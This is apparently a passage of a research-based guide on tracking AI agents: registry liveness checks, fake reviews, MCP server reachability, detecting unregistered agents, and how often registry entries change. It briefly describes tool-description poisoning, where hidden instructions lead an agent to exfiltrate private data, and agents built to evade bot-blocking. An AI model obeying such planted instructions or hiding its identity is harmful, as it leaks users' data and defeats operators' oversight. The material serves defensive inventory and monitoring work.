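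Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test of liveness. They suggest that the signals it needs already exist, namely whether the file address resolves and whether the file follows the format. A shared test would be better than a different one for every marketplace. But a test based on those two signals would pass 83% of the identities on BNB Smart Chain, nearly all of which list no service, so it should also include a call to a service.

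The earliest registrations were even emptier. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 on Ethereum, all created within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026. About ten weeks later, 7,856 had no file address. Of the 2,144 that had one, only 72 led to a file that Liu could retrieve and parse. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), which also covers Ethereum, describes adoption there as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow".

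A few owners made many of the early registrations. The 10,000 identities Liu studied belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest wallets held just over half. One transaction can register many agents, and the largest in Liu's data registered 182. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions created 15,607 identities across all of Ethereum.

Agents registered in a large batch may be genuine. On Base, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, which looks like a company registering agents for its customers. BNB Smart Chain has almost no batches but thousands of near-identical agents, so single registrations aren't a sign of quality. A large batch is a reason to contact a few of its agents before counting the rest.

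### Why 386,665 identities aren't 386,665 agents

A later count in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more than twice as large, at 386,665 ERC-8004 identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. The count is the sum of the totals that a public registry service gave for each chain. The researchers did not check whether endpoints answered, so the figure measures how many identities people have created.

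The May and August figures also can't be compared to measure growth, because the two studies evidently used different counting methods. The August count covers many more chains but has fewer identities than the May count on Ethereum (29,172 against 32,343) and Base (40,591 against 50,985). BNB Smart Chain, where so few of the May files listed a service, accounts for 238,206 of the August total.

Jin and colleagues checked for activity in one group, the 20,922 identities that list an MCP service. They sampled these identities on three chains and traced them to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since 1 January. Wallet transactions are better evidence of an active agent than a registration, but a person can operate a wallet by hand, and the study used the owner's wallet when an identity had no separate agent wallet. The period also starts four weeks before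 ERC-8004 launched, so some of the transactions may predate the agents.

### Fake reviews

Marlow can't test every supplier's agent itself, and might prefer to rely on other people's experience. ERC-8004 has a second registry for this purpose, where users score agents and label the scores. Some labels, such as "liveness" and "reachable", refer to the checks that Marlow wants to avoid repeating.

The registry compares wallet addresses to stop owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can create a new wallet, put a little money in it and write the review from there. The median fee for one review was $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum. Reviewers also don't have to show that they ever used the agent. In Xiong and colleagues' data, at least 98.7% of reviews on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

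To look for fake reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source, which made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain (about 45 of only 76) and 90.6% on Base. With the flagged reviews removed, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum had no reviews left, as did 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base.

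A shared source of money is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a company might fund the wallets of several honest employees. But some groups of wallets behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction.

Even honest reviews would be hard to use as a liveness check, because some Ethereum reviewers rated "reachable" as 0 or 1 while others scored it out of 100. ERC-8004 also provides for a third registry, in which independent checkers would record whether an agent did its work properly. Such records would come much closer to the last of the five checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three chains.

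### Servers behind a login

Contacting a server directly avoids the problem of fake reviews, but the server may require the caller to identify itself. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 MCP servers that their owners run on the internet. Of these, 29 came from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that lists and hosts servers. The Smithery sample had 50 popular servers, 50 from the middle of the ranking and 50 that few people use.

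Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection within five seconds. Of those, 63 required a login before completing the handshake, six failed for other reasons and seven showed the probe their tools. The share of "working" servers is therefore 4% of the 179 if only the seven open servers count, and 39% if the 63 that required a login count too.

A demand for a login also doesn't prove that a server is running. Smithery handles logins for all the servers it hosts through a gateway, a program that sits in front of them, and this gateway accounts for 53 of the 63 refusals. These refusals show that the gateway is running, but the server behind it may have crashed.

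Requiring a login keeps strangers from using Tessel's tools, but it also keeps Marlow or a registry from reading the tools' descriptions in advance. Sohail calls this the security-observability tradeoff. Tool descriptions are a known way to attack agents, because a malicious operator can hide instructions in them, such as an order to send private data elsewhere, and an agent may follow those instructions when it reads the list of tools. In this sample, a scanner that looks for such instructions could not inspect 83% of the reachable servers.

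The scanner rated all seven open servers safe, but this is weak evidence about servers in general. If a third of all servers had poisoned descriptions, seven servers picked at random would all be clean about 6% of the time. These seven also weren't picked at random, since their owners had left them open.

Sohail proposes that operators give customers a signed list of tools before the customers connect. Another proposal is a public log of tool definitions, which people could add to but not rewrite. A customer could compare the hash in the log with the one the server presents at login. Either method would show what a server claims to offer without letting strangers use it, but neither would show that the tools work. To check that, Tessel could give Marlow a test login that allows requests for quotes but no orders.

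The percentages shouldn't be applied to tool servers in general, because the sample is small and its date is doubtful. Sohail dates it to June 2025, but the official registry's first version records are later than that, and the paper cites a 2026 edition of its scanner. The date matters because Sohail treats the 29 official entries as the complete list of hosted servers. In August 2026, Afsar counted more than 12,000 servers in the same registry that were available only over the internet. If Sohail's measurements date from 2026, the 29 were probably a small part of the list.

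### Gone after three days

A server that responds today may stop responding within days. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, server directories and internet scanners, for addresses that might belong to MCP servers. Padilla's software then attempted a handshake with each address, in four runs during July 2026. Of the 464 servers that completed the handshake on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not complete it three days later.

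Padilla attributes the losses mainly to short-lived hosting. Developers put up a test version for an afternoon, run a server on a laptop that they later close, or let automated tests start a server and shut it down again. Some owners may have removed their servers for good. Other servers may still have been running. The software confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake without a login, so the 193 would include any server whose owner added a login on 22 July, and any that was too slow to answer on the day.

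Random failures can't be the main cause of the losses. If no server had really gone and each run had missed a random 41.6% of them, the run on 21 July would also have missed many working servers. The next run should then have found about as many new servers as it lost, but it lost 193 and found 25.

A fault that affected the whole 24 July run, such as a hosting company blocking the scanner, would fit those figures better. But the earlier runs also suggest heavy turnover. The four runs confirmed 640 different servers, of which 489 appeared on 21 or 24 July. The other 151 appeared only in the first two runs. The first run confirmed only 72 servers, so at least 79 of the 140 that answered on 18 July did not answer on 21 or 24 July.

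Much of the loss is probably real, then, although the exact rate is unreliable. Between 18 and 21 July the number of confirmed servers more than tripled while the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%, which suggests that the scan was uneven. A single later probe also can't distinguish servers that were permanently removed from those that go on and offline. Padilla's software records the type of error for each failed probe, but the paper doesn't break down the 193 failures by error type.

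Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, a common login standard, whereas most of the servers that Sohail reached required a login. These findings are compatible because Padilla had already excluded servers that required one to complete a handshake.

Agents that a business depends on are likely to last longer than these servers, many of which seem to be experiments. Tessel would lose orders if its sales agent went offline for three days. But Marlow's helpers are supposed to shut down after ninety seconds, so it isn't a fault if a probe finds that one is gone.

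### Running the checks

Marlow shouldn't list an agent as unresponsive after one failed probe. If working agents miss one probe in ten at random, relying on a single probe would wrongly list 10% of them as unresponsive, while requiring three failures in a row would cut that to 0.1%. The lower figure holds only if the failures are independent. Three probes sent within a minute could all fail because of the same five-minute restart, so Marlow should spread them over different hours and days.

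Each probe should record the time, the last check the agent passed and why it failed the next one. The reason determines what to do. If Tessel's domain name no longer resolves, Marlow should phone Tessel. If the agent asks for a login, Marlow needs credentials and should record the result as "not tested" until it has them. If the agent answers but quotes the wrong price, Marlow should stop ordering through it, even though it passed every simpler check.

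For its own agents, Marlow can combine probes with the heartbeats that Gosmar and colleagues propose. When an agent's heartbeats stop, the status server in their design may send a single request to an address the agent gave at registration. If nothing answers, the agent has probably crashed or lost its connection. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in its reporting. The server records a different reason in each case, but the agent stays marked unreachable until it reports again. The request can't reach an agent behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, so Marlow would have only the heartbeats for those agents.

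Published figures should state which check the agents passed and never present registrations as deployments. In the May 2026 blockchain data, people had registered 173,473 identities, of which about 12,000 had a valid file listing a service. The study didn't test whether those services answered. Reporting this as 170,000 AI agents would overstate the evidence at least fourteenfold. It would also leave out every agent running without a registration, because all of these checks start from an entry or a public address.

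## Finding agents that were never registered

Suppose an employee at Marlow's third factory writes a short script that reads customer complaints, uses an AI model to decide how to handle each one, and issues refunds. Nobody registers it, and it has no public address, so the probes that Marlow sends to registered agents can't reach it. Marlow can find it only from the traces it leaves on a laptop, in a log or on a website.

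### Where unregistered agents come from

Most people who run unregistered agents probably mean no harm. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) expect that the most common case is an employee who installs an agent to get more done, often without knowing that the company has a policy. They cite a study of nearly 10,000 developer environments by Snyk, a security company, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Developers install more of this software than other staff, so the share across a whole company is probably lower.

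Agents also come with software a company has already bought. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer records, lets its customers create agents by filling in a template. Staufer and colleagues found that these agents can run in the background without approval whenever the data changes. If Marlow's sales team switched one on, Marlow's list of approved software would include HubSpot but not the agent.

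The refund script is harder to find because it has no product name, installer or publisher's signature. Agents can create more programs like it, because an agent usually has the same rights as its user and can install packages, start tool servers and schedule scripts that call a model. Tracing these programs back to the agent that started them is a separate problem.

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to work out when unapproved scripts, servers and similar items would multiply faster than a company retires them. Let δ be the share of these items that the company retires each month, φ the share that can create more on their own, and σ the number that each of those creates per month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. If one in five can create more (φ = 0.2) and each of those makes one every two months (σ = 0.5), σφ is 0.1. The total would then keep growing at a company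 that retires 5% a month, but would reach a stable level at one that retires 15%. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model can't show whether any real company is above the threshold. Detection still matters in the model because a company can't deliberately retire an item it hasn't found.

### Where to look

The easiest place to start is the cloud platforms where a company builds its agents, since each platform can list its own. According to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents*, a product announcement, inventories are incomplete because most platforms can list only the agents built on them. Dataiku's product connects to several platforms, including those of Amazon, Google and Salesforce, and merges their lists. This could turn up an agent that one of Marlow's factories built and forgot. But somebody has to connect each platform first,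 and an agent that runs as a script on a laptop may not be on any of them. The announcement gives no figures for how many agents the product finds or misses.

Network logs have broader coverage. A company's web proxy, which passes on its staff's internet traffic, can record connections to model providers. Canale and Soulis describe a Microsoft tool that compares such traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications but can't discover applications outside it. The log also doesn't show which program on a laptop opened a connection, so the refund script could look the same as an approved assistant that uses the same provider. Laptops outside the office may bypass the proxy, and an agent that uses a model on its own machine produces no outside traffic.

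Credential logs can help find short-lived agents. Most agents need a key or a login to reach a model, a database or a payment system, and those systems can record each use. An agent that runs for ninety seconds between scans would still leave a record there. However, an agent that uses an employee's login will appear in the log as that employee. Marlow might notice logins at three in the morning, or a hundred requests in a minute, but ordinary automation produces those too. If the employee pays for a model privately, the record of that key's use stays with the model provider. Giving every registered agent its own credentials would make unregistered ones easier to spot, because an agent using a person's login would then be an exception.

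Developers often save an agent's settings alongside the code it works on, so code repositories are also worth searching. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories in *Scanning the Harness* (2026). Of these, 2,660 had at least two kinds of agent component, such as instructions, tool settings or definitions of helpers. Within that group, 1,063 had MCP settings and 773 had files defining subagents, which are helpers that an agent can call on. Marlow could search its private repositories the same way and learn about a subagent even when it isn't running.

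A settings file doesn't prove that anyone has ever run the agent. In 22 setups, a subagent file lacked a required description, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skips such subagents, according to its documentation. The proportions also don't apply to repositories in general, because Kapner and colleagues searched places where people advertise agent tools and then dropped 6,020 of their 9,295 candidates for having too few components or none. This kind of search also misses settings that developers keep on their own machines.

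### What a laptop scan can find

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence of agents on a laptop into six layers: the software's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration and history of use. They also divide agents and related software into nine classes: packaged desktop agents, command-line coding agents, code editors built around AI, assistants inside ordinary editors, programs that run models locally, browsers with built-in agents, frameworks for building agents, infrastructure such as MCP servers, and home-made scripts.

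On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including an installed extension, configuration folders and a project history. A home-made Python script that copied its behaviour left only two traces, which were a connection to Anthropic's servers and a shell (a program that runs commands). The installation records and history showed nothing because the only program involved was Python itself. If the script had hidden its connection behind an unknown service, nothing would have linked it to AI. Without the shell, a scan could still have shown that some program was connecting to a model, but not that it was acting on the answers.

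Canale and Soulis argue that flagging every program that holds a connection to the internet and runs commands can't work on its own, because every agent has a possible "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. For example, a script that checks an index of Python packages every five seconds and runs a command each time can look exactly like an agent. Any rule that ignores which service a program connects to must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. Details such as the timing of a model's streamed answers might separate real agents from real automation, but Canale and Soulis didn't test that.

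Their own program, Agent Detector, looks for agents by the services they connect to. Every hour, it scans a Windows laptop and compares the open connections with a catalogue of 184 entries, each a host name, a family of names or a range of addresses. If a program connects to one of these services and has also started a shell, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent. Separately, it looks for 39 known tools by their file names, installation records and other marks. It never blocks anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about company policy, which the user has to acknowledge.

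The catalogue has to be long because agents can reach a model by many routes. Only 50 entries are for model providers such as OpenAI. Another 29 are for platforms that host openly available models, 28 for web assistants, 25 for aggregators that resell many companies' models, 24 for developer tools and seven for relays, which pass requests on under a different domain name. The other 21 cover gateways, agent infrastructure and model downloads. The catalogue also goes out of date quickly. An earlier version lacked some of Anthropic's published addresses, and a folder that used to indicate one particular coding agent is now also used by a different product.

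The test used 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model provider open with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. It also included three AI components that weren't agents, such as a standalone MCP server, and nine harmless workloads to check for false alarms: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks and one case that an earlier version of the detector had misclassified. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with a standard user's rights and used the majority result. They compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules.

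| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with a secure connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a secure connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector also reported all three AI components.

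The program's perfect score overstates its accuracy. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when the whole test was repeated with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after it failed on some of these same cases. Even if the nine harmless workloads were a random sample, the absence of false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in three. The comparison is good evidence that the identity of the service helps separate agents from their twins, but it gives no reliable error rate for a company's laptops.

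The scans also took place within seconds of each agent starting, which makes detection much easier. An open connection shows only a numerical address, and many providers share their addresses with unrelated websites. Agent Detector therefore identifies the provider from Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up names. In a separate experiment with four such providers, it couldn't identify any connection more than 295 seconds after the start. For OpenAI the limit was about a minute. If an agent looks up OpenAI's address once and keeps the connection open for hours, an hourly scan has roughly a one in sixty chance of falling within that minute. Anthropic's connections don't have this problem because it reserves a range of addresses for its service.

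Many agents don't keep a connection open. One test agent called Anthropic's model every ten seconds and closed each connection after five. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. The tool missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that used a relay not listed in the catalogue, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. Constantly logging new processes and name lookups should catch more of the short-lived agents, though Canale and Soulis didn't evaluate this.

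Scanning laptops also means watching employees. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or documents, but hourly reports can together show when someone works with an agent. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before they introduce tools that can monitor staff. Before it starts scanning, Marlow would have to decide how long to keep the reports and who may see them.

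### Recognising agents on a website

Some agents never run on a company's laptops, but websites can still detect them when they visit, so Marlow could look for them on its own supplier portal. This is easy when an agent identifies itself, but only seven of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied publish both a stable browser signature and their internet addresses. A site needs both because anyone can copy a browser signature. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which is better evidence of its identity.

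Some developers have reasons not to identify their agents. Browser Use advertises that its web-browsing agent can get past bot-blocking systems. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, because it didn't identify itself. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so two companies using the same product may follow different practices. Only four of the 30 developers sent Staufer and colleagues substantive comments, so some products may identify themselves in ways their documentation doesn't mention.

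If an agent doesn't identify itself, a website can try to recognise it from its behaviour. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a seven-page site and sent six agents through it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the browsing agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Thirty human volunteers did the same tasks, and three traditional web crawlers made 30 visits each. The site recorded the timing of requests, their headers, how each visitor set up an encrypted connection, and mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers then trained a classifier made of many decision trees on most of the visits and tested whether it could identify the rest.

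The classifier identified every agent and human correctly from mouse and keyboard data, which the crawlers did not produce. Accuracy was 86% with timing alone, 82% with the request headers and 77% with the details of the encrypted connection. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT differed in their mouse movements and keystrokes, but their connections and headers were nearly identical, and the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from either.

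A site that wants to stop an agent before it copies anything has to identify it from far fewer requests. After three requests, the combined method had an F1 score of just over 60%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 100% as a perfect score. Timing alone stayed at around 30% early in a visit, because a few requests aren't enough to show a pattern.

The 100% result also depends heavily on the test site. The behavioural data included which pages each visitor opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. This makes them easy to tell apart from the other two on this site, but may not help on another. The human volunteers all used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed data that could reveal a visitor's equipment or network, the F1 score for identifying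 humans from their encrypted connections fell from 97% to 84%. The score with mouse and keyboard data stayed at 100%.

Kang and colleagues didn't test new versions of the agents, or agents that try to hide. The classifier also had no category for unknown visitors, so it would have had to put the refund script in one of its existing categories. Even a correct label identifies only the product. If two of Marlow's factories use ChatGPT's agent, the website's operator can't tell from these patterns which factory sent it, or whether either factory registered it.

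### Estimating how many are still hidden

Every method misses some agents, but comparing two of them can give an idea of how many. Biologists do this with fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a large company's laptop scan finds 400 agents and its credential log shows 300, with 200 appearing in both. The company has found 500 different agents. Of the 300 in the log, the scan also found 200, or two thirds. If the scan finds two thirds of all agents, its 400 must come from a total of 600:

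400 × 300 / 200 = 600

About 100 agents would then be missing from both sources.

The calculation assumes that an agent in one source is no more likely than any other agent to be in the second. That is rarely true, because agents that are easy to find in one way tend to be easy to find in others. In the next example, both sources are good at finding installed products and bad at finding scripts.

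| | Actually running | Found by scan | Found in log | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed products | 400 | 320 | 240 | 192 |
| Home-made scripts | 600 | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The company would see the same totals of 400, 300 and 200 and again estimate 600 agents. But 1,000 are running, and 500 of them are hidden, five times the 100 that the estimate implies. The installed products make up nearly all of the overlap, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are.

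Separate estimates for the two groups would fix this example. For the products, 320 × 240 / 192 gives 400, and for the scripts, 80 × 60 / 8 gives 600. But the second estimate depends on only eight shared agents. With seven, it would be 686, and with ten, 480. Separate estimates would also miss agents that neither source could detect, so the company's figures would be the same even if it had 300 more scripts running in virtual machines with private keys.

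Other mistakes make the estimate too high. A scan might list an agent by process name while the credential log lists it by account, and if the company fails to match 50 of the 200 shared agents, its estimate rises to 800. Two sources that cover different places, such as laptops and a cloud platform, will overlap little even if each is thorough. Both counts should cover the same period and use the same definition of an agent, or helpers that have already shut down will distort the result.

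The best sources to combine cover the same agents but fail for different reasons. A network log and Agent Detector would be a poor pair, because both depend on a list of known AI services and would miss an unlisted relay. Marlow could also plant 20 harmless test agents of different kinds, without telling the people who run the searches, and count how many they find. This measures detection directly, though only for the kinds of agent it planted.

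### How many companies have a complete list

According to Help Net Security, IBM's "AI in Motion" research found that fewer than one in five organisations keep a complete, current inventory of their AI systems. Enterprise DNA (2026) gives the figure as 18%, but describes the inventory as covering agents rather than AI systems. The difference matters because a company could list every AI product it has bought without knowing which agents its staff have built with them.

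The figure probably comes from IBM's 2026 survey of technology executives. Enterprise DNA lists it next to the finding that AI adoption is outpacing governance at 77% of organisations, which CIO Dive attributes to an IBM survey. According to IBM's (2026) method statement, its research institute and the consultancy Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 senior executives in 19 industries and 33 geographies from January to April 2026. All were responsible for decisions about technology or AI. ESG Dive (2026) reports that 70% of respondents to the same survey said their teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track.

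The survey reports executives' opinions of their own companies, and IBM sells software for managing AI, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The survey could still overstate how many inventories are complete, because an executive whose staff have never searched for unregistered agents may sincerely believe there are none. It would be more informative to ask when a company last searched, which methods it used and how many unregistered agents it found.

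## Keeping entries current: rechecking, expiry and withdrawal

Suppose Marlow finds the refund script at its third factory, and the script's author registers it properly. Two months later the author switches it to a cheaper AI model, raises the largest refund it can issue and moves to another job. The entry now lists the wrong model, limit and owner. Marlow could recheck entries on a schedule, or let them expire unless somebody renews them. To withdraw an agent, it also needs a way to stop the agent as well as change its entry. How often to recheck depends on how fast entries change, and the best figures for that come from tool servers.

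### How fast entries change

Bharti runs a commercial scanner that copies the official MCP registry every four hours and saves the copy if anything has changed. It saved 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers, including the few that disappeared. To find changes, Bharti compared hashes of each server's whole entry and of its description, which is limited to 100 characters.

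Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between snapshots, 75.2% did not change while being tracked. The 5% that changed most often produced 61% of all changes, and 350 servers changed ten times or more. Bharti tracked each server for at most 89 days, and for less time if it joined late, so some of the stable entries will have changed since.

Of the entries present on a given day, 11.9% on average changed within the next 30 days. This figure is fairly reliable, since three periods that didn't overlap gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure, 19.1%, is less reliable because it covers only servers from the first weeks, when the registry was small. Descriptions changed less often, 3.3% of them within 30 days and 6.9% within 89.

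New entries change the most. Bharti followed 5,594 new servers and found that changes fell from about 20 per 1,000 servers per day in their first week to about seven in their tenth. Developers are presumably correcting mistakes they notice soon after publishing. A first recheck after six months would miss this period, so it makes sense to recheck new entries after a week or two.

### Why the daily rate misleads

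On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to work out a monthly figure from this. An entry has a 98.535% chance of getting through one day unchanged, so its chance of getting through 30 days should be 0.98535 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 64.2%. The share that changes would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

The measured share was a third of that, and the gap grows over longer periods.

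| Period | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The calculation assumes that every entry is equally likely to change each day, regardless of its past changes. In a registry of 1,000 entries with 15 changes a day, only 1.5% of entries have changed after a month if the same 15 change every day, compared with 45% if no entry changes twice. The MCP registry is much closer to the first case than the calculation assumes, because its 15,805 recorded changes came from only 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 changes each.

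The registry's publication dates can make the wrong answer look right, because the registry resets them with every new version. At the end of the study, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, close to the predicted 35.8%, but that share also includes servers that had only just joined. Bharti's first attempt at the study relied on these dates and produced a plausible but wrong result.

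In the first version of the paper, Bharti underestimated how many descriptions a reviewer would have to reread. He used the share of descriptions that changed and got about 20 a day, but counting the changes directly gave 38.7. The share leaves out servers that arrive during the month, and it counts a description that changes four times only once. It is the right figure for judging how far to trust an old copy of the registry, but planning the work requires the number of changes.

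### Rechecking the entries that change most

Since a few servers produce most of the changes, Marlow might save effort by rechecking only those few. Past changes help predict future ones. Among servers present throughout the study, descriptions changed in the second half for 13.8% of those with a change in the first half and 2.8% of those without one.

To test the idea, Bharti ranked servers by how often they had changed during an initial period, then checked which ones changed afterwards. With an initial period of 44 days, rechecking the top 5% would have caught 26% of the known servers whose entries changed later, and with 60 days it would have caught 29%. Bharti's scanner reviewed descriptions, and for changes to those the figure was only about 20%.

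The ranking does so poorly because few servers have any history to rank. After 44 days, 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description at least once. A 5% budget allows 609 checks, enough to cover nearly all of those 613, and any further checks would go to servers that are tied in the ranking. The ranking also can't include servers that haven't arrived yet, which accounted for about half of later changes. The top 5% included only 9% to 12% of all the servers, known or new, whose descriptions changed.

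That is still about four times better than picking known servers at random, so the ranking could be useful to someone who can make only a few checks. It would be risky as Marlow's only method, because an agent that never changes its entry would always be ranked last, even if it had a payment credential with no limit.

### Content binding and sweeps

Bharti recommends content binding instead, which ties each review to the exact text the reviewer read. When someone approves an entry, the registry stores the text's hash with the approval. If the entry's hash later differs, the approval no longer counts and the entry goes back to a reviewer. Comparing hashes takes almost no computing time, so the software can check every reviewed entry several times a day.

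If someone raises the limit in the purchasing agent's entry from €5,000 to €8,000, for example, the approval lapses at once. Marlow's payment system could keep enforcing the old limit until a person approves the new one. Marlow would have to decide which fields the hash covers. If it covers the owner's phone number, changing that number will void a review of spending limits, so separate hashes for permissions and contact details would work better. The two programs also have to prepare the text the same way before hashing it. Bharti's first comparison wrongly marked 34 reviews as out of date because one program removed stray spaces and the other didn't.

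Content binding can't detect that the owner has left the company if nobody edits the entry, and it doesn't help with new entries that nobody has reviewed. Bharti therefore adds a sweep of the whole registry. The number of checks per day is the number of entries divided by the days between sweeps. For about 19,000 entries, a weekly sweep takes about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630. Content binding adds about 39 changed descriptions a day to recheck. Afsar later counted 24,135 servers in the same registry, which would raise the weekly sweep to about 3,450 checks a day and the monthly one to about 800. Marlow, with 60 entries, could do a monthly sweep by checking two a day.

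Handshakes are much easier to do in bulk than tool calls. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising in tool servers, describes sending a handshake to each of 332,130 endpoints on 12 November 2026 alone. The researchers considered only 39% of the tools safe enough to call. They called 77% of those, and only 46% of the safe tools returned a usable result. A daily sweep could therefore confirm that an endpoint responds, but it couldn't test most of the tools behind it.

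### Reviews that were out of date when made

A recent review can be based on an outdated description. Bharti's scanner uses an AI model to judge servers' descriptions, and it had 18,543 judgments in use on 28 July 2026. Of these, 747 (4%) referred to a description that the registry no longer published. In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the description after the scanner judged it. In the other 379, the scanner was working from an old copy of the registry, so it judged a description that was already out of date.

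More frequent reviews wouldn't have fixed those 379, because a new review of the same old copy would have been just as wrong. Expiry dates wouldn't have helped much either, since only 13 of the 747 judgments had passed theirs.

The scanner no longer judges anything from a copy more than 24 hours old. It also marks a judgment as stale when the description has changed, but it doesn't soften a failing judgment for that reason, because a publisher could then get rid of a bad result by changing a word. The figures come from one company's unpublished data, so nobody else can check them, and other scanners may have shorter delays. Marlow can easily avoid the problem by recording when a reviewer fetched an entry as well as when they approved it.

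### A census that found more change

Kraishan's results from the same registry seem to contradict Bharti's finding that three quarters of servers never changed. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or endpoints. In 40.6% there was at least one "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

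| | Bharti | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 89 days to 28 July 2026 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
| Servers counted | 18,748 that appeared in enough snapshots | 8,900 with more than one version |
| What counts as a change | Any difference in the entry | A different description, package or endpoint |
| Share that changed | 24.8% | 51.1% |

Most of the gap comes from which servers each study counted. Kraishan's percentages leave out 12,743 servers that had only one version, and so nothing to compare. If those servers count as unchanged, 21% of servers changed (4,547 of 21,643), slightly below Bharti's 24.8%.

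The close match is partly luck. Kraishan's data go back up to eleven months, which gave servers more time to change, but Bharti counted more kinds of edit, usually including a new version number with nothing else changed. The two studies counted the same thing only for descriptions. Kraishan's figures imply that 15% of all servers had rewritten their descriptions at some point, while Bharti found that 6.9% had done so within 89 days. The gap is about what one would expect, since Kraishan's data cover a longer period and include every server's first days.

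The word "silent" makes the 40.6% sound more alarming than it is. Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description.

Changes of host are a better reason to worry. Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their name in the registry but moved their endpoint to a different host. Anyone who had already installed one could be sending data to a new destination without being told. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. The 370 are only 1.7% of all servers, but many servers run on the user's own machine and have no endpoint to move, so the share is higher among those that do. Kraishan recommends asking users for consent again whenever the host changes. If Tessel's endpoint moved to an unfamiliar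 host, Marlow could hold its orders until someone had phoned Tessel on a number Marlow had before the move.

Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical review at installation would be out of date the same day. That conclusion is too strong, because the time appears to be measured from when a server is first published, and few people install a server on that day. Since nobody can edit a published version, a developer who spots a mistake an hour later has to publish another. A review done in a server's fifth month would probably stay current much longer.

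Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. The comparison doesn't account for size, and larger programs give the scanner more to flag and may also need more updates. Still, anyone with access to the registry can see these changes without reading a server's code, so the changes could help an inspector decide which servers to check first.

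### Changes that the entry doesn't show

Neither study contacted a running server, so a server whose entry never changed could have replaced every one of its tools.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers and compared each server's earliest tools with those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The tools of a typical server probably change less, because the developers in this sample were unusually active: their servers averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three in the official registry.

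The same researchers tested servers listed on Smithery every week for three months. The share that responded properly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. But in Bharti's data, only 133 servers were missing from the official registry at the end of a similar period. The two studies cover different sets of servers, but together they suggest that many entries stay listed after their servers stop working, partly because the official registry doesn't let developers delete their entries.

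A tool can change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 servers, then repeated the same requests over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers, although every server still had the same version number.

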